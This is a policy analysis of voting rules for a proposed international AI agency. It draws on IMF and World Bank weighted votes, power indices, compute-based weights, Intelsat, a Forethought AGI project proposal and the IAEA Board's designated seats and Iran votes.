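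Finally, rich states can offer poor ones benefits in return for their votes. The United States and China can both offer chips, cloud computing and training for officials, and a small state with no data centres has little reason to refuse these in return for its vote on someone else's training run. The November draft would have failed if 11 states had switched from yes to no, or if 22 of the states that abstained had voted no. Under a two-thirds rule, a rich state would need to win over more states to pass a proposal but fewer to block one.

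States also court votes under other voting rules, and poor countries may see courting as one of the attractions of equal voting, because having a vote that larger states want gives them bargaining power. The agency could use a secret ballot for decisions where courting would do the most harm, such as whether a state has broken the treaty. A state that had paid for a vote could not then check that it got one, but citizens could not check how their own government had voted either.

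## How does weighted voting work at the IMF and the World Bank?

The IMF has 191 members and weights their votes mainly by how much money they contribute. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, Japan 6.14%, China 6.08% and Nauru, a Pacific island state, 0.03% (Petróczy, 2026, *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*).

### From quota to vote

Each member pays the IMF a subscription called its quota. Quotas are measured in Special Drawing Rights (SDRs), whose value follows a basket of five currencies. According to the IMF's *Diriyah Guiding Principles* (2026), a member's quota also determines most of its votes, fixes its share when the IMF issues new SDRs, and guides how much it can borrow.

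A 2008 formula guides the size of IMF quotas. It combines four measures of a country's place in the world economy: GDP (50%), openness to trade and payments (30%), economic variability (15%) and foreign reserves (5%). The GDP figure is a blend of GDP at market exchange rates (60%) and at purchasing power parity (40%) (IMF 2010). The formula also includes a "compression factor" of 0.95, an exponent that slightly narrows the gaps between countries, according to the IMF's glossary of quota terms. If one country's result is 1,000 times another's, compression reduces the ratio to about 708. Members then negotiate the actual quotas, so a country can stay well below its formula share for years.

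Each IMF member gets one vote for every SDR 100,000 of its quota, plus the same number of basic votes as every other member. Under the IMF's *Proposed Amendments of the Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund*, which are now in force, basic votes make up 5.502% of all votes, or about 1,450 per member. They account for nearly all of Nauru's 1,480 votes but only about 0.5% of China's 306,281.

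### How a threshold becomes a veto

The IMF can approve loans and decide many other matters by simple majority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund*. The nine largest members together have just over half the votes. Other decisions need 70% or 85% of all votes, including those of members that abstain. The IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) lists setting interest rates on loans and suspending a member's voting rights among the decisions that need 70%. Changing quotas, selling gold, issuing special drawing rights and expelling a member need 85%. Amending the treaty needs 85% of the votes and the approval of three fifths of the members.

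The United States can veto any IMF decision that requires 85% of the votes, because the other 190 members together hold only 83.51%. China would need partners to block such a decision, and could do so with India, Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Iran, since the six countries hold 15.2% of the votes. Germany, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium could also block it together. When a decision requires 70%, even the United States, Japan and China combined fall just short of a blocking minority.

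The United States has a veto because of its share of the votes, though the treaty doesn't name it as a veto holder. The veto has survived a large fall in that share. The founders assigned the United States 31% of the quotas in 1944. The original treaty, in govinfo's copy, required four fifths of the votes to change quotas, so any share above 20% was a veto. The American share later fell below 20%, but members raised the threshold to 85%. Changes to quotas and to the treaty now need 85% of the votes, so the United States can block any reform that would take its share below 15%.

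The IMF's Executive Board of 25 directors handles its daily work and usually meets several times a week, according to the IMF. The largest members each elect their own director, while most others form groups called constituencies. A director casts all of a group's votes as one block. In the IMF's *Executive Directors and voting power* (2015), for example, one director represents both Armenia, with 1,658 votes, and the Netherlands, with 52,362. The director casts Armenia's votes with the rest of the group's even if Armenia disagrees.

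Grouping can also leave many countries represented by few directors. The Bretton Woods Project, a British organisation that monitors both institutions, reported in *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) that 46 sub-Saharan African countries shared two directors. The region gained a third director in 2024.

### The World Bank and China's veto in Asia

A country's voting share differs between the World Bank's several arms. The World Bank's *United States* (2026) lists the US share of votes as 16.05% in the arm that lends mainly to middle-income countries (the IBRD), 9.56% in the arm for the poorest countries, 17.00% in the arm that invests in private companies, and 14.81% in the arm that insures investments. A member's IBRD votes again combine some basic votes with votes based on the shares it holds, but its shareholding doesn't determine how much it can borrow.

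Amending the IBRD's treaty takes 85% of the votes, so the United States, with 16%, has a veto there as well. Increasing the IBRD's capital takes only 75%, so the United States cannot block that alone.

China has a similar position in the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in Beijing in 2016 and which the United States has not joined. The bank's most important decisions, such as raising capital, electing the president or amending the treaty, need the support of two thirds of the members, holding three quarters of the votes. China has about 26% of the votes, so it can block these decisions alone. Both AI powers therefore already belong to banks where their share of the votes gives them a veto, though the rules don't grant them one by name.

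### Measuring voting power

The IMF calls a member's share of the votes its "voting power", but that share can be a poor guide to how often the member changes the result. The Banzhaf index measures this directly. It is calculated from every possible coalition (a set of members that might vote yes) with enough votes to win. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. Each member's share of power is the number of winning coalitions to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members.

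Suppose states A, B and C have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51.

| Winning coalition | Votes | Critical members |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | A and C |
| A, B and C | 100 | A |

B and C together have only 50 votes, so they lose without A. A is critical three times, and B and C once each. A therefore has 3/5 of the power, and B and C have 1/5 each, even though one of them has 49 votes and the other has one.

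A state can even have votes but no power. Petróczy cites Luxembourg, which had 1 of 17 votes in the Council of what is now the European Union from 1958 to 1972. A decision needed 12 votes. Every other member had an even number of votes, so no group of them could cast exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote never made the difference.

Petróczy calculated the index for all IMF members in the Board of Governors, where each member has its own seat. The table shows some of the results.

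| Measure | United States | Japan | China | India | Nauru |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 2.63% | 0.03% |
| Share of power at a 50% threshold | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 2.43% | 0.03% |
| Share of power at an 85% threshold | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.73% | 0.05% |

When a decision needs only a simple majority, the United States has considerably more power than its share of the votes suggests. The other votes are spread over 190 members, and they tend to cancel out if those members vote independently, so one large block often decides the result.

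The bottom row gives the United States no more power than Japan, even though the United States has a veto, because the index treats every coalition as equally likely. Under that assumption, coalitions with 85% of the votes are extremely rare, and most of them only just reach the threshold, so losing any large member would defeat the proposal. In reality, governments negotiate first and often vote on something that nearly everyone supports. Such a proposal passes with 93.86% of the votes if only Japan votes no, but fails if only the United States does. The index is much more useful for ordinary majority votes than for measuring a veto.

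Petróczy also tested every threshold from 50% to 87% to find which would bring members' power closest to their vote shares. The best match was 58% or 59%, depending on how she measured the gap. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power, and no member's power differs from its vote share by more than about 3% of that share. However, only 26% of coalitions can pass a proposal at that threshold, compared with about half at a simple majority. An earlier rule of thumb by the researcher Ruff gives a similar threshold for the IMF, about 61%. It takes the square root of the sum of the squared vote shares, adds 1 and halves the result.

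The 58% figure wouldn't carry over to an AI agency with two large members. In the weighted council of 15 described earlier, the United States and China have 4 votes each and the other 13 states have 1 each. At a simple majority of 11 votes, each AI power has 19.0% of the votes and 19.2% of the power, already a close match. Raising the threshold to 14 votes would increase each one's share of power to 21.0%.

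Alliances complicate these calculations. Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide (2025), in *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes*, count only the winning coalitions with the fewest members, on the theory that states prefer to share the gains with as few partners as possible. They also let allied states bargain first as a bloc. Without blocs, their method gives shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the example of 50, 49 and 1 votes. Applying it to the IMF as of March 2025, they found that alliances changed the distribution of power significantly. Negotiators estimating how much power a proposed AI agency would give China would therefore have to guess which states would vote with China, because they cannot learn that from any power index.

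### Why the weights are out of date

China's economy is more than four times as large as Japan's, but China has slightly fewer IMF votes. China's current share of the votes is also slightly smaller than the 6.25% share of quotas it was assigned in 1944.

The last general realignment took more than five years to come into force. In 2010 the Board of Governors approved a reform that doubled total quotas from SDR 238.5 billion to SDR 477 billion, according to the IMF, and raised China's share of the votes from under 4% to about 6%. The reform depended on a treaty amendment that needed 85% of the votes and so could not pass without the United States. Congress didn't approve it until December 2015, and the reform took effect on 26 January 2016. Meanwhile, China had proposed and founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened that same month. Some observers saw the new bank partly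 as a response to the delay.

The delay also held up the next review of quotas, the fifteenth. The treaty calls for a review at least every five years, and the IMF's *Report of the Executive Board to the Board of Governors* records the governors' regret that this one had missed its December 2015 deadline. Members closed it in 2020 without increasing quotas.

In the sixteenth review, which ended in December 2023, members agreed to raise all quotas by half in proportion, so the shares would hardly change. Many members would have supported realigning the shares at the same time, according to Context.ph, but they left that for the seventeenth review. Even this increase still needs approval from Congress, because it requires the consent of members with 85% of the quotas and the United States has about 17%. The journalist David Lawder reported that a US spending bill passed in March 2026 left the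 increase out. In May the Executive Board moved the deadline for consent to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still working to secure approval a month before that deadline.

The IMF's seventeenth quota review has produced principles but no new quota shares. The Diriyah principles, which members adopted in April 2026, call for shares that better reflect the world economy while protecting the poorest members. They also warn against changing any member's share too much in a single review, so even a successful review would probably close only part of the gap between shares and economic weight. The Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 wrap up* (2026) notes that the review cannot conclude until the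 US Congress approves the money agreed in the sixteenth review.

Members also disagree about the formula. Bessent insists in *Secretary Bessent IMFC-DC Statement* that any realignment must rest on a new formula, and that the case for future reviews must depend on whether the IMF needs more resources. Boston University's introduction to a report by Colodenco and colleagues calls applying the 2008 formula politically unfeasible, although the members agreed to it. Nordquist and Christoph (2024) point in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* to American and Japanese reluctance to increase China's role substantially. They warned that countries would see the review as illegitimate if it ended, as they expected, in 2028 without changing both the formula and the vote shares. Agreeing on a formula evidently doesn't end the bargaining, because members can still argue over whether to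 apply it.

The World Bank's 2025 review of shareholdings also ended without a realignment, because too few members supported issuing new shares. Bessent welcomed the review's conclusion.

### Borrowers and creditors

Critics from developing countries object to the weights themselves as well as to the delays. Tricontinental, a left-wing research institute, calculates that a person in the Global North has as many IMF votes as nine people in the Global South. *The Governance*, an older essay that the Group of 24 developing countries posted in 2024, blames the imbalance partly on the decline of basic votes. Each member used to have 250 basic votes, and that number stayed the same as quotas grew. Together, those votes would have made up about 11% of the total at the 1944 quotas, but would make up only 1% at today's. The 2008 reform stopped this decline by fixing the share of basic votes at 5.502%,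 although each new member still reduces what the others get.

In September 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors from the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, called for the IMF and the World Bank to change their governance to reflect the modern world economy, according to Sputnik.

Creditors argue that the countries that supply the money should control how the IMF lends it. If borrowers had a majority, they could vote for easier terms, and the contributors might stop paying in, which would leave less for anyone to borrow. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank supports part of this argument, because China also wanted weighted votes when it became that bank's largest contributor.

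But borrowers also have a lot at stake, because they pay interest that covers much of the IMF's running costs and their citizens live with the spending cuts or tax rises that the IMF attaches to its loans. The creditors' argument is a good reason for weighting votes by contribution, but it doesn't justify the present weights. China would presumably pay for a larger quota, and by the creditors' logic it should then have more votes than Japan. Bessent accepts that shares should reflect members' positions in the world economy, so his disagreement with the BRICS is mostly about the formula and the timing.

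### Would the same conditions hold for an AI agency?

Weighted voting was acceptable at the IMF largely because members contribute money that others borrow. A larger contributor has more to lose from bad loans, and nobody can dispute how much it has paid. The IMF also rarely constrains its largest contributors. It can criticise American economic policy, but it can impose conditions only on countries that borrow.

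Little of this would apply to an AI agency. The United States and China might pay most of its budget, but inspections would cost little compared with the value of the training runs at stake. Their main contribution would be to obey the limits, which, unlike money, they could not provide in advance. If votes followed the size of a country's AI industry, measured by compute, for example, the governments with the most to lose from a halt would have the most votes on whether to order one. For much the same reason, IMF creditors object to letting borrowers set the terms of their own loans.

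Weighted voting would make more sense for decisions about money. If the agency ran a fund to buy computing time for poorer members, the countries that paid into it could reasonably expect more say over its spending. The US Congress made a similar demand in 1985, when it called for weighted votes on the UN budget.

Copying the IMF's weights would also fail. At an 85% threshold, the United States could block a decision alone and China could not, so China would have little reason to join. Raising the threshold to 94% would give China a veto, but it would also give Japan one, and Germany could block decisions with only Norway's help. Negotiators would have to agree on new weights that both AI powers accepted, and on a way to revise them. The IMF's last realignment took effect in January 2016, about six weeks after OpenAI was founded. A treaty could recalculate the weights every year without a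 vote, but a state that expected to lose its veto as a result might refuse to sign.

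## Could votes follow computing power, chip production or investment?

If negotiators rejected the IMF's weights, they would need another measure of how much each state matters to AI, and their choice would largely determine which state controls the agency. Computing power is an obvious candidate because proposals already use it to set training limits. Negotiators could also count the chips or chip-making machines that a state produces, the money it invests in AI, or the money it pays to the agency.

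### What each measure would count

The newest national figures for compute come from *Geopolitics of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses customs records and production data to estimate where AI chips go. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips that China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for everyone else. The American lead is growing. In the first half of 2026, 78% of new compute went to the United States, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

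The totals look much the same if compute counts toward the country whose companies own it. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other American companies owned some of the rest. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same ownership data and puts China's share at about 11%, measured in gigawatts of power.

Ownership matters far more to the countries that host foreign data centres. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates alongside the United States as the most competitive places to build, mainly because large projects move fastest there. An American company's data centre in Abu Dhabi would earn votes for the Emirates if votes followed location, and for the United States if they followed ownership. A poorly drafted treaty might count it twice. *AI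 supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) finds similar gaps elsewhere in the industry. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position by headquarters and four by territory. Neither the location of an activity nor that of the company's headquarters proves that a government controls the activity.

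Allocating votes by chip production would give a completely different ranking. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), so Taiwan would have nearly all the votes. If the agency credited the companies that design the chips, most votes would go back to the United States, because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's compute. If it counted the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, the Netherlands would have every vote, since the Dutch company ASML is their only maker. A broader measure, trade in AI-related goods, would favour China, which has 18% of the world total, ahead of Taiwan with 12% and Hong Kong with 11%, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade in The Asset. Trade figures also include other countries' goods that pass through a port, which presumably explains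 Hong Kong's position.

Investment favours the United States even more than compute does. The website *US vs China* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. But these figures exclude Chinese state spending, and China would object to the omission.

Basing votes on contributions to the agency would give the United States and China the most similar shares. Under the UN's budget scale for 2025 to 2027, the United States owes 22% and China about 20%, and an AI agency could adopt the same scale.

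| Basis for votes | Largest holder | China's share | Who gains compared with installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, by location | United States, 72% | about 10% | – |
| Compute, by owner | United States, at least 71% | about 11% | countries whose companies build abroad |
| Manufacture of leading AI chips | Taiwan, almost all | small | Taiwan |
| Most advanced lithography machines | Netherlands, all | none | Netherlands |
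| Trade in AI-related goods | China, 18% | 18% | China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore |
| Private AI investment | United States, 23 times China's | small | United States |
| UN budget scale | United States, 22% | about 20% | China, Japan and much of Europe |

### Who would control the result?

A state has a veto when its share of all votes is more than 100% minus the threshold, because the other states together then can't reach the threshold. It needs more than 15% of the votes to block a decision when the threshold is 85%, and more than 33.3% when the threshold is two thirds. A state whose own share reaches the threshold can pass any decision alone.

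With 72% of the votes, the United States could pass any measure alone under a simple majority or two-thirds rule. Under an 85% rule, it would need partners with another 13% of the votes. The Chinese engineer Wu Hequan gives very different figures. He puts the United States' share of global computing capacity at 46% and China's at 21%, according to Li (2026), *China's share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030*, in the state-run Global Times. Wu doesn't define the measure, and he may be counting ordinary servers as well as AI chips.

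| Threshold | Epoch AI's shares (72%, 10%, others 18%) | Wu's shares (46%, 21%, others 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | The United States passes anything alone | China and the others can outvote the United States, 54 to 46 |
| Two thirds | The United States passes anything alone | The United States has a veto; with China it can just pass a proposal |
| 85% | The United States has a veto; China does not | Each has a veto |

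If decisions required 85% of the votes, the United States and China together would be three percentage points short on Epoch AI's figures. The other states could therefore block a proposal that both countries supported, if nearly all of them voted against it. If votes followed the UN budget scale, the United States and China would each have a veto at 85% but not at two thirds, and the other members could outvote the two combined under a simple majority rule.

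### Disputed numbers and Taiwan

Whether China has a veto could thus depend on a dispute over statistics. 何 reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. With an 85% voting threshold, China would have a veto if votes were based on the number of chips, but not if they were based on computing power. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because little information is public.

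Smuggling adds to the uncertainty about China's share of computing power. Researchers usually measure compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same capacity. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total, which implies about 1.3 million from other sources. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million. On these rough numbers, China's share is 8% without smuggled chips, 12% with the middle estimate and 17% with the highest. Only the highest share would let China block decisions that need 85% of the votes, and to claim those votes it would have to declare chips imported in breach of American export controls.

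Figures for the Gulf are less reliable. Voronoi (2025) ranks the United Arab Emirates second in the world, with computing power equal to more than 23 million H100 chips. That is more than Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world, so it probably includes planned sites, which may never open. If votes followed this figure, the Emirates would hold over a quarter of them, enough to block any decision that needs an 85% majority.

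Taiwan raises a political problem as well as a statistical one. China claims it as a province, and few governments recognise it as a state. If the treaty gave votes for chip manufacture, China would reject letting Taiwan cast its own, and Taiwan's friends would reject adding them to China's. Leaving them out would produce a measure of chip-making that excluded the place where most of it happens. Even the trade dataset that World Trade Atlas uses lists Taiwan under "Other Asia" rather than by name. The Asian Development Bank is a partial precedent, since it weights votes by shareholding and has both China and "Taipei,China" as members. But Taiwan's vote there is small, and China would find it much harder to accept Taiwan holding a majority.

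Any set of weights would also go out of date quickly. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's stock of compute grew at the same rate for five years, the interval between IMF quota reviews, the chips used to set the original votes would make up only about 1% of it. Forecasts don't help much because they disagree. Wu expects China to have 30% of global capacity by 2030, whereas Europe 2031 assumes it will have about 15% of AI compute by 2031. If votes followed compute and decisions needed an 85% majority, a veto would take more than 15% of the votes, so China would have one under Wu's forecast but fall just short under the other.

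### Votes as a reward for building

A more basic objection is that compute weights would reward states for building what the agency exists to limit. Suppose China has 10% of the compute and decisions need 85% of the votes, so that any state with more than 15% has a veto. If nobody else builds anything, China could get a veto by increasing its compute by about 59%. The United States could respond by building more too, so the voting rule would give both states another reason to race. A government that closed a data centre or postponed a chip order for safety's sake would lose votes.

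Compute weights might make states more honest about their computing power. A training limit gives governments a reason to hide data centres, but a hidden data centre would earn no votes. The effect is probably weak, because a government that hid a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would forgo only about 0.6% of the votes, and one willing to break the treaty would surely value the cluster more than those votes. Weights based on production have a milder form of the same problem, since Taiwan and the Netherlands would gain votes by selling more chips and machines to other countries.

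It's also unclear what other states would get from joining. The United States could safely join with 72% of the votes, because the other members couldn't outvote it. But if decisions required two thirds of the votes or less, the United States could pass them alone, and the other members would be paying for inspectors it controlled.

### Caps, basic votes and square roots

Drafters can keep the weights but make them less unequal. They could give every member some basic votes, as the IMF does, or cap the largest share. They could also base votes on the square root of each state's compute, so that a state with 100 times as much compute as another would have only ten times as many votes. This would reduce the differences between states far more than the IMF's compression factor does.

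Suppose an agency has 20 members, with 72% of the compute in the United States, 10% in China and 1% in each of the other 18. The table compares the results. Under the cap, no state may have more than 25% of the votes, and the excess goes to the states below the cap in proportion to their compute.

| Rule | United States | China | Other 18 together | Veto at two thirds | Veto at 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
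| Compute alone | 72% | 10% | 18% | United States | United States |
| Half of votes equal, half by compute | 38.5% | 7.5% | 54% | United States | United States |
| Square roots | 28.6% | 10.7% | 60.7% | nobody | United States |
| Cap of 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | nobody | United States and China |

Basic votes would reduce China's share, because its 10% of the compute is twice the average for the 20 members, and equal votes pull every state's share towards that average. Using square roots would barely raise China's share. Only the cap would give the AI powers equal votes, and it would do so by ignoring a sevenfold difference in compute. The United States would presumably recognise that the cap had been chosen to produce this result.

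To handle rapid change, the agency could recalculate votes every January from an average of the previous three years, which would stop a single large purchase from creating a sudden veto. But averaging would also make votes lag behind current figures, and states would still have a reason to build before each count. With a cap or a guaranteed minimum, a government would at least know in advance how much power it could lose.

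### How Intelsat did it

Intelsat, the satellite organisation, combined several of these devices. Each member's votes matched its share of the investment, which was based on its expected use of the system. Negotiators estimated use from international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that they also counted American domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, such as calls to Hawaii and Guam, which raised the American share. The United States began with 60.1% of the votes. New members could receive no more than 17% between them, and the American share could never fall below 50.5%.

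The United States needed 12.5 points from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least some Europeans had to agree. For decisions on satellites, the budget, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days, and the United States could then go ahead with the support of those three allies alone. In practice members took most decisions unanimously, perhaps because everyone knew that the United States could go ahead without the Europeans once the 60 days had passed.

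The United States accepted that its position would later weaken. The first agreement was interim and included a promise to negotiate again. The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, capped US votes at 40% however much the country used the satellite system. Forethought argues that Washington traded later influence for speed and for control over early choices, especially the type of satellite. Washington also expected its technological lead to shrink. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to make that trade.

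Voting by use also suited Intelsat because it wanted members to use its satellites. A state could gain votes by making more telephone calls without harming anyone, but building larger training clusters to gain votes could do harm.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. The paper proposes a joint project that would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research outside the project.

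Votes would follow shares of equity in the project. The United States would have 52%. Eight other founders (the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would together have 15%. Countries that had agreed not to train frontier models would share 10%, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale to other countries and to companies, but companies' shares would carry no votes.

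Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The table assumes that the eight smaller founders split their 15% evenly and that all the equity carries votes.

| In favour | Votes | Founders | Major decision |
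|---|---|---|---|
| All nine founders, nobody else | 67% | 9 | passes |
| The United States and seven founders, nobody else | about 65% | 8 | fails |
| The United States, five founders and all non-founders | about 94% | 6 | passes |
| The United States, four founders and all non-founders | 92.5% | 5 | fails |
| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | fails |

The United States would have a veto, and so would any four other founders together, although those four would have only 7.5% of the votes. China could join but not as a founder. Even if China bought all of the equity for sale, it would have only about 24% of the votes, too few to block a major decision alone.

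The American share of the vote could rise above two thirds. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only shares with votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%. The founders' count would then be the only check on the United States. Forethought includes that count in its main proposal but not in the draft treaty in its appendix, so under the draft the United States could make every decision alone.

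The draft also gives the project some regulatory powers. Members would need the project's approval to train a model with more than 10^27 operations, and the project could change that limit. Neither power appears in the list of major decisions, so a simple majority would presumably be enough to use them. In that case, the United States could set every member's training limit and decide who may exceed it.

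Forethought's proposal would also restrain the United States by means other than votes. Half of the project's compute would be outside American territory, and the leaders of all the founding states would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and the parts would work only if two thirds of the founders agreed. If the technology worked, it would prevent an outvoted government from simply taking the model and leaving. In Maggi and Morelli's theory, voting rules cannot solve that problem by themselves.

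### From a joint project to a regulator

ITER, the fusion experiment under construction in France, is another joint project, and its members include both the United States and China. The European Union pays about 45% of the construction cost, and the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and Russia pay about 9% each. ITER's 2006 agreement requires unanimity for the most important matters, such as appointing the Director-General. On most others, members seek consensus and, if that fails, vote with weights based on their contributions. The United States and China agreed to contribute equally, so their weighted votes are equal. Negotiators for an AI agency could agree on the votes they want and then set the contributions to match.

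But a joint project gives its members benefits that a regulator doesn't. Intelsat's members received satellite service and a return on their money, and members of Forethought's project would receive profits, access to models and the right to buy advanced chips. A state might accept 2% of the votes in return for those benefits. A regulator mostly imposes limits, and states with few votes would want some assurance that the limits applied to the largest developers.

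An American majority lets the main investor in a joint project proceed with the work, but it would suit a regulator less well because the United States could reject any finding against an American company. Intelsat's falling vote requirement wouldn't solve this, because nothing could pass without the American votes even after 60 days. A falling requirement would be useful for a halt order only if no single state's agreement were compulsory. It would be safer to copy the interim agreement, which would let an agency start with rules that the AI powers accept and oblige them to negotiate again by a fixed date.

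## Should the leading AI states have reserved seats, as on the IAEA Board?

If negotiators can't agree on how to weight votes, they could give every council member one vote and reserve some seats for leading AI states. The IAEA's Board of Governors works this way. It has 13 designated seats, which go to states for their technical standing, and 22 seats that the General Conference fills by election. Wasil and colleagues see this mix as common in security agreements, which tend to give technically advanced states extra power while securing places for each region.

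### How the IAEA fills its Board

Under Article VI of the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board chooses the designated members every year. It starts with the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which includes producing source materials such as uranium. The Statute also divides the world into eight areas. If an area has none of the ten, the Board adds the most advanced state there. Three areas currently get a seat this way, bringing the number of designated members to 13.

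The General Conference elects the other 22 members for two-year terms. Latin America gets five of these seats, Western Europe and Africa get four each, and Eastern Europe gets three. Two go to the Middle East and South Asia combined, and South East Asia and the Far East get one each. The remaining two can go to any of several areas in Africa and Asia. Nearly all elected members must leave the Board after one term, but the Board can designate the same state every year.

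Each Board member has one vote, and none has a veto. Only decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority, though the Board can add other subjects by simple majority. If all 35 members vote, the 22 elected members can outvote the 13 designated ones. A two-thirds majority is then 24 votes, so any 12 of the designated members can block a decision that requires it.

States have been careful to protect this kind of power. When Spain proposed a larger Board in 1985, Belgium argued that no reform could succeed unless it preserved the "blocking third", according to *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026), a history of the Board's membership based on the agency's archives.

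### Designation in practice

The Statute doesn't define "most advanced", which leaves the Board a lot of discretion. The ten states that received seats in 1957 as the most advanced in the world or in their area all also had designated seats in 1973. One of them was Australia, which mines uranium but has never had a nuclear power station. Mayhew records that in 1969 the United States described the designated states as "de facto permanent members". But their seats aren't completely secure. In 1977 the Board gave South Africa's seat to Egypt because of apartheid, not because Egypt had overtaken it in nuclear technology.

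Several governments wanted a formula instead. In 1982 Spain proposed giving designated seats to the states with the most nuclear generating capacity, using figures the IAEA had verified. In 1988 a working group compared six criteria for sharing out seats: the number of states in each area, population, nuclear power, research, production of source materials and financial contributions. It concluded that relying on any one of them was futile. In the 1990s an expert group found fair support for a list of criteria but couldn't agree on how much each should count.

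The Board acted much faster when China joined the agency in 1984. It agreed without discussion to create another designated seat, and China took the seat that year, six years before the necessary amendment entered into force. By then, African, Middle Eastern and South Asian states had spent seven years asking for more elected seats and had received none.

### Why the Board has not grown since

In 1999 the General Conference approved an amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 members, 18 designated and 25 elected. Two thirds of the agency's members must accept the amendment. By 2025 that meant 120 states, and only 68 had accepted. The threshold rises as states join, and was 96 in 2007. Since 2017 about one state a year has accepted the amendment. At that pace, reaching 120 would take another 52 years, even if no new members joined.

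The amendment also requires a list assigning every member state to an area, which both the Board and the General Conference must approve by 90% of the votes. No list exists that they could agree on. Arab governments have refused to have Israel in the Middle East area before a peace settlement, and no area has to accept any state. Mayhew reports that Kazakhstan tried for three decades to join an area before the Far East group admitted it in 2025. Twelve states still have no area and so cannot stand for election.

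Meanwhile, the IAEA's membership has tripled, and the share of members with a Board seat has fallen from 23 of 60 in 1957 to 35 of about 180 today. An AI treaty could avoid this problem with a council that grows automatically as states join, as Spain proposed for the IAEA. Alternatively, the treaty could put the number of seats in an annex that the assembly can change by vote. The AI powers would probably accept an annex only if the assembly couldn't use it to abolish their seats.

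### The votes on Iran

The Board usually decides by consensus. Before its September 2005 vote on Iran, it had voted only twice in two decades, both times on North Korea, according to the Indian news site Rediff. It has since voted on Iran many times, and the table lists five of the most important decisions.

| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
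| 24 September 2005 | Finds Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | abstained |
| 4 February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | in favour |
| 12 June 2025 | Finds Iran in non-compliance again | 19 | 3 | 11 | against |
| 10 June 2026 | Demands information and access | 21 | 3 | 10 | against |
| 9 September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council again | 23 | 3 | 8 | against |

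In 2005 Venezuela cast the only vote against the resolution. The IAEA's *Board of Governors Vote Tally* (2005) lists Brazil, Mexico and South Africa among the states that abstained and India among those that voted in favour. Russia abstained after failing to remove the passage that made referral to the Security Council automatic, according to the German broadcaster DW. But the resolution set no date for the referral, RFE/RL reported, and this left several months for diplomacy. By the following February, Russia and China were willing to vote for the referral.

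Neither government supported the later resolutions. Burkina Faso voted no with them in 2025, and Niger did so in 2026. France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States proposed both of the 2026 resolutions. The Board stopped short of a referral in June, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026), but made one in September. One member could not vote in June because it had not paid its contributions.

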